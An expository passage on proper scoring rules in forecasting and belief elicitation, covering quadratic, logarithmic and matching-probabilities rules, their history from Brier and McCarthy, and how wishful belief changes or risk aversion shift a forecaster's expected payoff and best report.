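# Proper scoring rules and the incentive to change one's stated or held beliefs

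## What is a proper scoring rule, and what does it guarantee?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading someone who states a probability. The payment depends only on the probability she states and on whether the event happens. Stating the probability she really holds gives her an expected payment at least as high as stating any other. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to grade rain forecasts. Economists use them to learn what subjects in laboratory experiments believe, and forecasting tournaments use them to compare entrants. For example, Good Judgment Open uses a quadratic rule and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

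The guarantee applies to a person whose belief is already settled when she states it. But people can come to believe what comforts them or what it is in their interest to think, and when a person's belief changes, so does the payment she expects. How much the expected payment changes, in which direction, and whether anyone would change a belief on purpose to raise it depend on features of the rules that appear even in a very small example.

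### A forecaster who believes 0.7

Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. This number is her belief, p. The weather service asks her for a probability, and the number she chooses to give is her report, q, which can differ from p. Under the quadratic rule, the service pays her 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it rains and 1 − q² dollars if it stays dry.

| Report q | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payoff at belief 0.7 |
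|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The last column shows her expected payment, with the rainy payment weighted by 0.7 and the dry one by 0.3. Raising her report from 0.7 to 0.9 earns her 8 cents more if it rains and 32 cents less if it doesn't, which lowers her expected payment by 4 cents.

For any belief and any report the expected payoff is

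p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p − 2q, which is zero only at q = p, and the second derivative is −2, so q = p is a maximum. The expression can also be written as 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The part before the last term depends only on her belief. The last term is the amount she expects to lose by misreporting, and it equals the squared distance between her report and her belief, which is why reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both cost her four cents.

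A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, the report q = p yields at least as high an expected payoff as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report yields less. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the zero-one rule as an example of one that is proper but not strictly proper. It pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. Our forecaster's expected payoff is 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.9 or 0.51, so she can't gain by lying but has no incentive to report her exact belief.

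Many natural-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose a rule pays q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not, where q is the reported probability of rain. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected payoff of 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.70 from reporting 1. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, points out that under this linear rule the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

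The logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is also strictly proper. It pays log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. The derivative of the expected payoff is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is again zero at q = p. The payments are never positive, but adding a constant to both would not change the incentives. With natural logarithms, our forecaster expects −0.611 from reporting 0.7, −0.693 from 0.5 and −0.765 from 0.9, so overstating by 0.2 lowers her expected payoff nearly twice as much as understating by 0.2. If she reports certainty and is wrong, her loss is infinite.

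A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that the forecaster's belief is accurate, because her expected score is calculated with her own p. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but it rains on only three such days in ten, reporting 0.7 still maximizes the score she expects, but she will score worse on average than a better-informed colleague.

### Where the idea came from

Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for colleagues at the US Weather Bureau, who had argued for decades over how to grade a forecast. He complained that grading schemes encouraged forecasters to engage in "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out a forecast's effect on the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He proposed adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities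 and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others) and averaging over the days. This penalty runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for always giving probability 1 to a category that did not occur. With just two categories, rain and no rain, it is twice the amount by which the quadratic payment falls short of 1. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten days, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have scored 0.42 by saying 0.3 every time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that some authors minimise a penalty while others maximise a reward.

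Brier proposed a scoring rule but no general theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of propriety, in a 1956 paper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea to Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had wanted a way to pay a weatherman that would get him to report his actual subjective probabilities and also to carry out whatever costly experiments his employer would have thought worthwhile. His solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

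McCarthy used convex functions to characterise all the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage treated the subject in 1971 as part of the foundations of subjective probability, and *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised McCarthy's result. McCarthy wrote in his letter that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the original result, affecting the case of just two possible weathers. McCarthy added that he had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version of the theorem that covers the two-outcome case.

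### Paying in chances of a prize

A payment in dollars gives the right incentive only to someone who wants to maximize expected dollars. Experimenters have therefore looked for schemes in which the report affects only the chance of winning one fixed prize.

The matching-probabilities mechanism defines belief in terms of indifference between bets. Someone believes that rain has probability 0.7 if they are indifferent between a ticket that wins a prize if it rains and a ticket that wins the same prize with a known chance of 70%. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) describes how Charles Holt and Angela Smith used the procedure with subjects who watched coloured balls being drawn from one of two urns and had to say how likely it was that the balls came from urn A.

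1. The agent reports a probability q for the event.
2. The experimenter draws a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If t is no greater than q, the agent receives a bet, which wins the prize if the event happens.
4. If t is greater than q, the agent receives a lottery, which wins the same prize with chance t.

With probability q the draw leads to the bet, which wins with chance p. With probability 1 − q it leads to the lottery, and since the draw then lies somewhere between q and 1 with all values equally likely, the lottery wins on average with chance (1 + q)/2. The agent's overall chance of winning is therefore

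pq + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = ½(1 + 2pq − q²).

The derivative of the chance of winning with respect to the report q is p − q, where p is the belief, so reporting honestly is again best. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report gives a 0.745 chance of winning, while a report of either 0.5 or 0.9 gives a 0.725 chance.

Suppose the forecaster thinks the bet has a 70% chance of winning. If she reports 0.9 and the experimenter draws 0.8, she gets the bet, when an honest report would have given her a lottery with an 80% chance. If she reports 0.5 and the draw is 0.6, she gets the 60% lottery instead of the 70% bet. Misreporting never improves her chance of the prize, and it lowers that chance when the draw falls between her belief and her report. This argument assumes only that she prefers a higher chance of the prize. Healy presents the mechanism to subjects as a list of 100 rows, each a choice between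 the bet and a lottery whose chance rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The report marks the row at which the subject switches from the bet to the lottery, and one row picked at random determines the payment.

The binarized scoring rule keeps the quadratic formula but pays in chances of winning a prize instead of dollars. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, award a fixed prize when the forecaster's error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. If the error is squared and the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a report of 0.7 has a 0.91 chance of winning the larger prize if it rains and a 0.51 chance if it does not. These probabilities match the earlier dollar amounts, and at a belief of 0.7 they combine to a 79% chance. Because there are only two possible prizes, the agent's attitude to risk does not affect which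 report is best. Expected utility equals the utility of the smaller prize plus the chance of winning the larger one times the difference in utility between them, so it rises whenever that chance rises.

Healy points out that the binarized quadratic rule requires the agent to treat "91% if it rains, 51% if it does not" as equivalent to a flat 79%. To do so, she must combine her own uncertain belief with the experimenter's known odds by ordinary multiplication, which people do not always do. The list form of the matching mechanism avoids this requirement because each row needs only one comparison between two tickets, and Healy ranks it above the binarized quadratic rule for that reason. This ranking does not establish how either performs with real subjects.

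### The expected-score function

All of these schemes can be drawn using a picture due to Savage. The horizontal axis is the agent's belief p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected payoff. Each report appears as a straight line, because the expected payoff from a fixed report is p times one fixed number plus (1 − p) times another. Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 0.7 rises from 0.51 at the left edge, where the agent is sure of dry weather, to 0.91 at the right edge. The line for 0.5 is flat at 0.75, and the line for 0.9 rises steeply from 0.19 to 0.99.

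Healy starts with simple bets. If a risk-neutral person can choose between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it does not, her choice shows whether she thinks its probability is above or below one half. Adding a third option, a certain $75, sorts beliefs into three groups, with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75. Each further option divides beliefs more finely, and with an option for every possible report, her choice reveals her exact belief.

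An agent with belief p chooses the report whose line is highest at p. The expected-score function G(p) is the height of that line at p, so the graph of G is the upper edge, or envelope, of the whole family of lines. Under a proper rule, the highest line at p is the one for the report p, so G(p) is also the score an honest agent expects. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p², which has its minimum of 0.75 at p = ½ and rises to 1 at either end.

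The upper envelope G of a family of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never rises above the chord joining two of its points. Take two beliefs and a third between them, and consider the line that is highest at the middle belief. This line meets G there and lies on or below G at the two outer beliefs. Because the line is straight, its height at the middle belief is a weighted average of its heights at the outer two, so G at the middle belief is no greater than the same weighted average of G at the outer two. The argument does not depend on the quadratic rule.

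It also runs backwards. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, draw its tangent at each point q, and let the tangent's heights at the two edges be the payments:

payment if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

payment if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q).

If an agent believes p but reports q, her expected payment is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. The tangent lies on or below the curve, and the gap between them at p is the expected payment she loses by misreporting. By the McCarthy–Savage theorem, as Gneiting and Raftery state it, the proper rules for two outcomes are, technicalities aside, exactly those constructed in this way, and the strictly proper rules are those whose G is strictly convex. Substituting G(q) = 1 − q + q² into the two formulas gives back the quadratic payments.

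The more sharply G curves, the more strongly a rule discourages small misreports. A small misreport lowers the expected score by about half of G″(p) times the square of the misreport, where G″ is the second derivative of G. For the quadratic rule, G″ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic rule, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 1/2 and grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1. Healy shows that when the payments are chances of a prize, no rule can keep G″ above the quadratic rule's value of 2 everywhere. Chances lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of any tangent to G must lie between −1 and 1. The slope of G can therefore rise by at most 2 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the quadratic rule spreads that rise evenly.

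Under the matching mechanism, an agent who honestly reports a belief p wins with probability G(p) = ½(1 + p²). This curve bends half as much as the quadratic score's, and it rises from ½ at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, whereas the quadratic curve is symmetric. The mechanism's winning chance equals half the quadratic score plus an extra ½ if the event happens. Because that bonus depends on the event but not on the report, it doesn't change the best report, though it does change how much an agent with a given belief expects to win.

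### What the guarantee takes for granted

The derivation for the rain forecaster varied the report q but held the belief p fixed. With p fixed, choosing a report means choosing among the heights of different lines at that one point. If p can also change, the agent can move along G, and propriety alone does not determine which direction raises its expected score.

The derivation also assumed that the agent holds a single probability p. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert consider agents who hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected score across that range. Such an agent reports the probability in the range that makes G smallest. Someone who can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.8 would report 0.5 under the quadratic rule, because G is smallest there.

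The example assumed that an extra 8 cents is worth the same to the forecaster however much money she already has. This isn't true of a risk-averse forecaster, so her best report under a rule that pays in dollars generally differs from her belief. Schemes that reward forecasters with chances of winning a prize are designed to remove this problem.

The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster has no other stake in the weather. If she owns a farm that needs rain, she may prefer to understate the chance of rain so that she is paid more if it stays dry. Schotter and Trevino note that Hossain and Okui acknowledge this kind of problem for the binarized rule, and add that other mechanisms share it.

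The guarantee also assumes that her report does not affect the event. The formula treats p as independent of q, which is safe for rain but much less safe for a bank manager asked in public how likely a run on the bank is. If others act on her report in ways that matter to her, the score is only part of her incentive.

Finally, she has to understand the rule well enough to see which report is best for her, though she doesn't need to know any theory. Chambers and colleagues treat a scoring rule as a menu of payments. A person who picks the best item behaves as though she held a probability, even if she doesn't think in those terms, but she must be able to tell what the items are worth. Brier expected forecasters to learn this through practice, and thought a little experience would stop them from forecasting only zeros and ones. After several months' use on experimental six-hour rain forecasts,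 he reported some initial criticism, which he attributed mostly to misunderstanding of the method or to forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

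## How does changing a belief alter the payoff an agent expects?

Suppose the forecaster's evidence still supports a 0.7 chance of rain, but she has a garden, likes the thought of rain, and has talked herself into believing 0.9. If the weather service asks for her probability, she will answer 0.9, and she won't be misreporting because she now believes it. Her original belief is p = 0.7 and her distorted belief is p̂ = 0.9.

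An expected payoff is an average weighted by probabilities, so changing the forecaster's belief from p to p̂ gives two ways to calculate it. Her actual expected payoff weights the payments for her report by the original belief, p, while her perceived expected payoff weights the same payments by p̂. A colleague with the same evidence but no garden would calculate the actual payoff, and the forecaster would calculate the perceived one.

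### From 0.7 to 0.9

Suppose a weather service rewards a forecaster using the matching-probabilities mechanism. She reports a probability q of rain, and the service draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1. If r is below q, she gets a bet that wins a prize if it rains. Otherwise, she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with probability r. If the prize is 1, her expected payoff equals her chance of winning, which is ½(1 + 2pq − q²) when she believes the probability of rain is p.

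| | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by a belief of 0.7 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Weighted by a belief of 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.905 |

Propriety concerns comparisons between reports within a row, where the belief is fixed, and in both rows the honest report does better. The forecaster who has come to believe 0.9 has changed both her row and her column. Her expected chance has risen from 0.745 to 0.905, a perceived gain of 0.16. By her original belief, her chance has fallen from 0.745 to 0.725, an actual loss of 0.02.

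These numbers can be broken down by the value of the random draw t, which sets the lottery's chance of winning. If t is below 0.7, she holds the bet on rain with either report. Her actual chance is the same, but she now thinks the bet wins with chance 0.9 instead of 0.7. This happens 70% of the time, so it adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to her perceived payoff. If t is between 0.7 and 0.9, her new report gives her the bet instead of a lottery that wins 80% of the time on average. The swap lowers her chance of winning by 0.1 under her original belief and raises it by 0.1 under her new one. This happens 20% of the time, so it adds −0.02 to the actual payoff and +0.02 to the perceived one. If t is above 0.9, she gets the same lottery as before. Seven-eighths of the perceived gain therefore comes from being more optimistic about a bet she would have held anyway. She would perceive that part of the gain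 even if she had already reported 0.7 and could not revise it, in which case her perceived payoff would be the 0.885 in the table.

For any p and p̂, substituting into the formula gives

actual expected payoff = ½(1 + 2pp̂ − p̂²)

perceived expected payoff = ½(1 + p̂²).

The actual payoff is ½(p̂ − p)² lower than the honest payoff of ½(1 + p²). The perceived payoff minus the honest payoff is ½(p̂² − p²), which is positive when p̂ is above p and negative when it is below. If the forecaster had instead lowered her belief to 0.5, her actual payoff would again be 0.725, but her perceived payoff would be 0.625.

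Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, give the formula for the actual payoff, multiplied by the size of the prize. They use it to model volunteers who judge visual patterns while waiting for a possible electric shock. They note that this payoff is highest at p̂ = p, so someone who cared only about it would not deceive herself. In an appendix, they also let the agent enjoy looking forward to her accuracy payment, and that enjoyment depends on the perceived payoff. The comparisons between rules below are calculated from published formulas and are not themselves published results.

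The "actual" expected payoff measures what the distortion costs her given the evidence she had, but her original belief may itself have been wrong. If it really rains on 85% of such days, a report of 0.7 wins 85% of the time and a report of 0.9 wins 86% of the time. Her wishful thinking would then have earned her a little money by luck.

### The same calculation for any proper rule

The graph of the expected-score function G contains both figures. To find the perceived payoff, go to p̂ and read the height of the curve, G(p̂). To find the actual payoff, start from that point and follow the tangent back to p. For the matching mechanism the curve at 0.9 has height 0.905 and slope 0.9, so going back 0.2 along the tangent lowers the payoff by 0.18, to 0.725. In symbols, for any proper rule with a smooth G,

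perceived change = G(p̂) − G(p)

actual loss = G(p) − G(p̂) + (p̂ − p)G′(p̂).

The slope G′(q) is the payment for a rainy day minus the payment for a dry day, both for a report of q. Under the matching mechanism, a forecaster who reports 0.7 wins with chance 0.955 if it rains and 0.255 if it stays dry, a difference of 0.7. The mechanism has given her a stake in rain, so thinking rain more likely makes her prospects look better. At least for small changes of belief, an agent always seems to gain by moving her belief towards whichever outcome pays her more.

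Gneiting and Raftery call the actual loss the divergence between the two beliefs. Under a strictly proper rule, it is positive whenever the beliefs differ, but it need not be the same in both directions. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is 0.154 when a belief changes from 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.116 when it changes from 0.9 to 0.7. Savage showed that for two outcomes the loss is symmetric only if it depends on the squared distance between the beliefs, as it does under the quadratic rule and the matching mechanism.

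### Which way the perceived gain points

The table below shows the same move from 0.7 to 0.9 under five rules. The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome that occurs, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Rule | Honest payoff at 0.7 | Actual payoff after the move | Perceived payoff after the move | Belief at which G is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
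| Matching probabilities | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.910 | 0.5 |
| Spherical | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.906 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.325 | 0.5 |
| Zero-one | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.5 |

The perceived payoff rises in every row, but this is partly because she starts at 0.7. If she instead starts at 0.3 and drifts down to 0.1, her perceived payoff rises from 0.79 to 0.91 under the quadratic rule but falls from 0.545 to 0.505 under the matching mechanism. The quadratic G, 1 − p + p², is lowest at one half, so a forecaster who becomes surer of either outcome expects smaller errors and a higher payoff. The matching G rises steadily as p goes from 0 to 1, so only a stronger belief in rain raises the payoff she expects.

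With the quadratic rule, the perceived change in expected score is (p̂ − p)(p̂ + p − 1) and the actual loss is (p̂ − p)². A forecaster who moves from 0.3 to 0.7 perceives no change, because the expected score is the same at both beliefs, but she has lost 0.16 by her original belief. If she moves from 0.3 to 0.9 instead, she perceives a gain of 0.12 but has lost 0.36. The gap is widest under the logarithmic rule. Someone who moves from 0.7 to certainty of rain expects a score of 0, the best possible, but by her original belief her expected score is minus infinity.

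Under the zero-one rule, which is not strictly proper, a forecaster who raises her belief in rain from 0.7 to 0.9 expects a higher payoff, but her actual payments don't change because she predicts rain either way.

The matching mechanism's expected score slopes upward because the mechanism is a list of choices between a bet and a series of lotteries. Healy works out which expected-score functions such a list can produce. The slope must be 0 at a belief of 0 and 1 at a belief of 1, and the expected score at a belief of 1 must be 1. An agent who reports 0 always receives a lottery, so the event doesn't affect her chance of winning. An agent who reports 1 always receives the bet, so the event alone determines whether she wins. At a belief in between, the slope equals the probability that she ends up with the bet. That probability can't be negative, so on every such list an agent with a stronger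 belief in the event expects at least as high a payoff as one with a weaker belief. The experimenter can reverse the direction by writing the list with bets against the event.

Small details of procedure can also change the direction. The model of Engelmann and colleagues has the random number ranging over the whole interval from 0 to 1. In their laboratory, subjects first said whether a striped pattern leaned left or right, and then stated a confidence between 50% and 100% that this answer was correct. The computer drew its random number from the same upper range. If every number there was equally likely, a subject with confidence c who reported it honestly won with chance

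(2c − 1)c + 2(1 − c)(1 + c)/2 = 1 − c + c².

This is the expected-score function of the quadratic rule. Since subjects chose the direction before stating their confidence, it applies to a belief in "left" anywhere from 0 to 1. A subject who grew surer of either direction would have perceived a better chance of winning the accuracy prize. Taken literally, the model's formula would give a perceived advantage to believing "right". This difference matters little for the paper's central comparison, which concerns the shock, but it matters for predicting the effect of the accuracy payment itself.

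### Tilting the curve with fixed payments

An experimenter can change which beliefs carry a higher expected payoff without changing the incentive to report honestly. Healy writes the quadratic rule with a separate fixed payment for each outcome, b₁ if the event happens and b₀ if it doesn't. These payments add pb₁ + (1 − p)b₀ to the expected payoff of an agent with belief p. This sum doesn't depend on the report q, so the best report is still q = p, and any misreport reduces the expected payoff by the same amount as before. Gneiting and Raftery state more generally that adding any payment that depends only on the outcome leaves a proper rule proper and a strictly proper rule strictly proper.

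The sum does depend on p, however, so it adds a straight line of slope b₁ − b₀ to G. Suppose the weather service pays the quadratic score plus an extra dollar on dry days. The expected-score function becomes 2 − 2p + p², which falls throughout, from 2 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If a forecaster drifts from 0.7 to 0.9, her expected payoff falls from 1.09 to 1.01, but her actual loss is still 0.04. If the extra dollar is paid on rainy days instead, G becomes 1 + p², exactly twice the matching curve, and the same drift looks like a gain of 0.32.

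In forecast evaluation, scores are hard to compare between places, since a forecaster in a desert can earn a high average by saying "dry" every day. One remedy is to subtract the score that a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, would have earned on the same day. If that frequency is 0.3, the reference earns 0.51 on a rainy day and 0.91 on a dry one under the quadratic rule. Subtracting those amounts is the same as adding a fixed payment for each outcome. The expected-score function becomes (p − 0.3)², and its lowest point moves from 0.5 to 0.3. A forecaster who drifts from 0.4 to 0.5 has an actual loss of 0.01 with or without the subtraction. She perceives a loss of 0.01 under the plain quadratic rule but a gain of 0.03 under the adjusted one, because she now expects to outscore the reference forecast by more.

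Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the scoring rules used in practice were always symmetric, with the lowest expected score at a probability of one half. He developed a family of asymmetric rules to measure skill better and make scores from different situations more comparable, and he applied a quadratic rule from this family to a large set of precipitation forecasts. He wanted to grade honest forecasters fairly, but a different rule also changes which beliefs an agent can expect to score well with.

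This works only if the fixed payments are added to the score. Meteorologists often divide the improvement over the reference by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. In the example above, a perfect forecast would have beaten the reference by 0.49 on a rainy day and by 0.09 on a dry one. Dividing by these numbers makes errors on dry days count more than five times as heavily as errors on rainy days. A forecaster who believed 0.7 and expected to be graded on that day alone would do best to report 0.3. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the quadratic version, the advantage of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

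Two schemes can offer the same expected payment at one belief but differ in how that payment changes as the belief changes. Healy suggests a way to equalise the matching mechanism and the binarized quadratic rule when the researcher has a guess, say 0.3, about the subject's belief. A coin flip determines whether the subject faces the quadratic rule or receives a 30% chance of the prize. A subject who believes 0.3 then wins with chance 0.545 under either scheme, and a small misreport reduces that chance by the same amount under both. If her belief rises to 0.4, her perceived chance of winning rises by 0.035 under the matching mechanism but falls by 0.015 under the adjusted quadratic rule. An experimenter who compared the two schemes with subjects prone to wishful thinking might therefore see different reports even after equalising the stakes.

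### Why no strictly proper rule can remove the effect

Fixed payments can tilt G in either direction. If they could also level it, the agent would expect to earn the same whatever she believed. A rule that pays a dollar regardless of the report has this property, but it is proper only in the weak sense, because every report earns the same as the truth.

Under a strictly proper rule, G, the expected payoff from honest reporting, cannot be level over even a short range of beliefs. Suppose G were level between 0.6 and 0.8, and consider the straight line that gives the expected payoff from reporting 0.7 at each belief. The line touches G at a belief of 0.7, where that report is honest, and lies on or below G everywhere else, because no report has a higher expected payoff than the honest one. A straight line that touches a level stretch at an interior point and never rises above it must itself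 be level, so the line coincides with G from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent who believes 0.65 therefore expects the same payoff from reporting 0.7 as from reporting 0.65, which means the rule is not strictly proper.

The argument also applies to a stretch that is straight but sloping, so G must curve everywhere. This is the strict convexity condition in Gneiting and Raftery's theorem. A strictly convex curve can take the same value at no more than two beliefs; the quadratic G, for example, has the same value at 0.3 and 0.7.

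An experimenter could still remove the slope at one chosen belief. Suppose she knows that the forecaster's evidence supports 0.7, and adds to the matching mechanism a payment worth 0.7 of the prize on dry days. The slope at 0.7 is now zero, but 0.7 is also the lowest point of the curve, so changing the belief in either direction raises the payoff the forecaster expects. Moving to 0.9 brings a perceived gain of 0.02, equal to the actual loss. To choose this payment, the experimenter would also need to know the belief already, so she would have no reason to ask for it.

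The variation in expected payoff that fixed payments cannot remove depends on how strongly the rule penalizes misreports. Suppose the second derivative of the expected payoff G, which measures the penalty for small misreports, is at least k at every belief. The average of G(0) and G(1) must then exceed G(½) by at least k/8, so the expected payoff varies by at least k/8 over the range of beliefs, whatever fixed payments the experimenter adds. For the quadratic rule, k is 2 and the expected payoff varies by exactly the minimum of ¼, from 0.75 to 1. For the matching mechanism, k is 1, so the minimum is ⅛, but the expected payoff varies by ½. Fixed payments could remove three-quarters of that variation but no more.

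Smaller payments reduce the perceived gain from changing a belief. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a 1963 proof by Toda that a linear transformation of a strictly proper rule is also strictly proper, so an experimenter can divide every payment by 100 and the rule will remain strictly proper. But the actual loss from a distorted belief and the penalty for misreporting shrink by the same factor. The same trade-off appears if the experimenter draws the lottery chances in the matching mechanism only from the range between 0.9 and 1. The expected payoff then varies by just 0.05 across all beliefs, but someone who believes the probability is 0.2 has no reason to report 0.2 instead of 0.8.

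### Why small distortions cost so little

The actual loss and the perceived change differ in both size and how they grow. The table shows both as the forecaster moves further from 0.7 under the matching mechanism, again with a prize of 1.

| Distorted belief | Actual loss | Perceived gain | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.00005 | 0.00705 | 141 |
| 0.75 | 0.00125 | 0.03625 | 29 |
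| 0.80 | 0.00500 | 0.07500 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 0.02000 | 0.16000 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 0.04500 | 0.25500 | 5.7 |

The loss depends on the square of the distortion, so a distortion a tenth as large causes a hundredth of the loss. This follows from propriety, because the honest report maximizes the actual payoff and a smooth curve is level at its maximum. For a small distortion d, the actual loss under any smooth rule is about ½G″(p)d². The perceived change in payoff is about G′(p)d + ½G″(p)d². Its first term is proportional to d, so wherever G′(p) is not zero, that term dominates when d is small enough.

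The curve of expected score against belief is flat at its lowest point, so the perceived gain from a small change in belief there no longer exceeds the actual loss. Under the quadratic rule, someone whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.6 perceives a gain of 0.01 and suffers an actual loss of 0.01.

The financial loss from changing a belief can be tiny. Engelmann and colleagues offered a prize of €20 in half of the 216 trials of their first experiment, and paid out on one randomly chosen trial from that half. Under the laboratory procedure described above, a subject whose confidence drifted from 0.7 to 0.8 on one trial lost 20 cents in expectation if the computer chose that trial, and about a fifth of a cent before the computer chose. Almost any comfort she drew from the distorted belief could have outweighed that loss, which is why economists who model people as choosing their beliefs usually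 find that some distortion makes people better off.

The flat region is narrower where G curves more sharply, and under the logarithmic rule G curves more and more sharply near certainty. If a forecaster's evidence supports 0.99 and she drifts to 0.999, her expected payoff falls by about 0.00008 under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule it falls by 0.014, slightly more than if she had drifted from 0.7 to 0.77.

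## When does a forecaster gain by misreporting a belief that stays fixed?

A small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly, so a small incentive can be enough to make her misreport. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and goes on believing it. She may still prefer to report a different number because she dislikes risk or has other money that depends on the weather.

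### Disliking risk

Under the quadratic rule, an honest report of 0.7 pays more if it rains than if it stays dry. A risk-averse person values an extra cent more when she has less, so she prefers to lower her report, which reduces her payment if it rains and raises it if it stays dry. The table assumes that x dollars are worth √x to her and that she considers this payment on its own.

| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment | Sure payment she likes equally well |
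|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.790 | 0.778 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

By reporting 0.65 she gives up a quarter of a cent of expected payment for a safer prospect that she values slightly more.

To find her best report, write S₁(q) for the payment if it rains, S₀(q) for the payment if it stays dry, and u for her utility, the value she places on money. She chooses q to maximize pu(S₁(q)) + (1 − p)u(S₀(q)). Raising q by a tiny amount d adds 2(1 − q)d to the rainy payment and takes 2qd from the dry one. At the best report the expected gain and loss in utility balance:

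p(1 − q)u′(S₁(q)) = (1 − p)qu′(S₀(q)),

which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁(q))/u′(S₀(q)).

She therefore reports odds of rain equal to her own odds multiplied by the ratio of an extra cent's value to her if it rains to its value if it stays dry. If she is neutral about risk, the ratio is 1 and she reports her belief. With square-root utility, u′(x) = 1/(2√x), and a belief of p = 0.7 leads her to report q = 0.653. The same condition holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule, because the two payments change by (1 − q)G″(q)d and qG″(q)d, and the common factor G″(q)d cancels.

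Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy described this effect in 1970 for the quadratic rule and particular utility functions. Armantier and Treich's *Eliciting Beliefs*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2013, extended the result to every proper rule for two outcomes that pays the same for either outcome when the report is one half. Risk-averse forecasters shift their reports towards one half under all of these rules, and more risk-averse forecasters shift them further.

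With three or more outcomes, a forecaster may move some of her reported probabilities away from an even split. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) consider a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 and is scored by a logarithmic rule. Under the utility function they choose, she reports probabilities proportional to the square roots of her beliefs, or about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. Her first probability rises above one third, even though the ratio between any two of her probabilities moves closer to 1. They show that a firm relying on such reports could reject a project when its forecaster is more optimistic and accept it when she is less optimistic.

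### Larger and smaller payments

Experimenters often keep payments for beliefs small, hoping to limit this shading. With square-root utility, their size makes no difference. Multiplying every payment by 100 multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, so she still reports 0.65.

For other utility functions size does matter. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a formula for the logarithmic rule and a forecaster with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−αx). If α is 1 when x is in dollars, a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.60 when each point of score is worth a dollar, 0.68 when it is worth ten cents and 0.52 when it is worth ten dollars. In general, Armantier and Treich show, larger payments increase the shading if relative risk aversion rises with income and reduce it if relative risk aversion falls. (Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes gambles over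 a given percentage of her income.)

A forecaster's best report depends on whether she adds the payment to what she already has. If the square-root forecaster adds the score to $10 she already has, her best report is 0.696 instead of 0.653. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that the best report approaches the belief as payments become tiny compared with wealth. Armantier and Treich point out that the gap need not shrink steadily, so halving the payments could move the best report further from the belief before further cuts brought it closer.

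### A stake in the event

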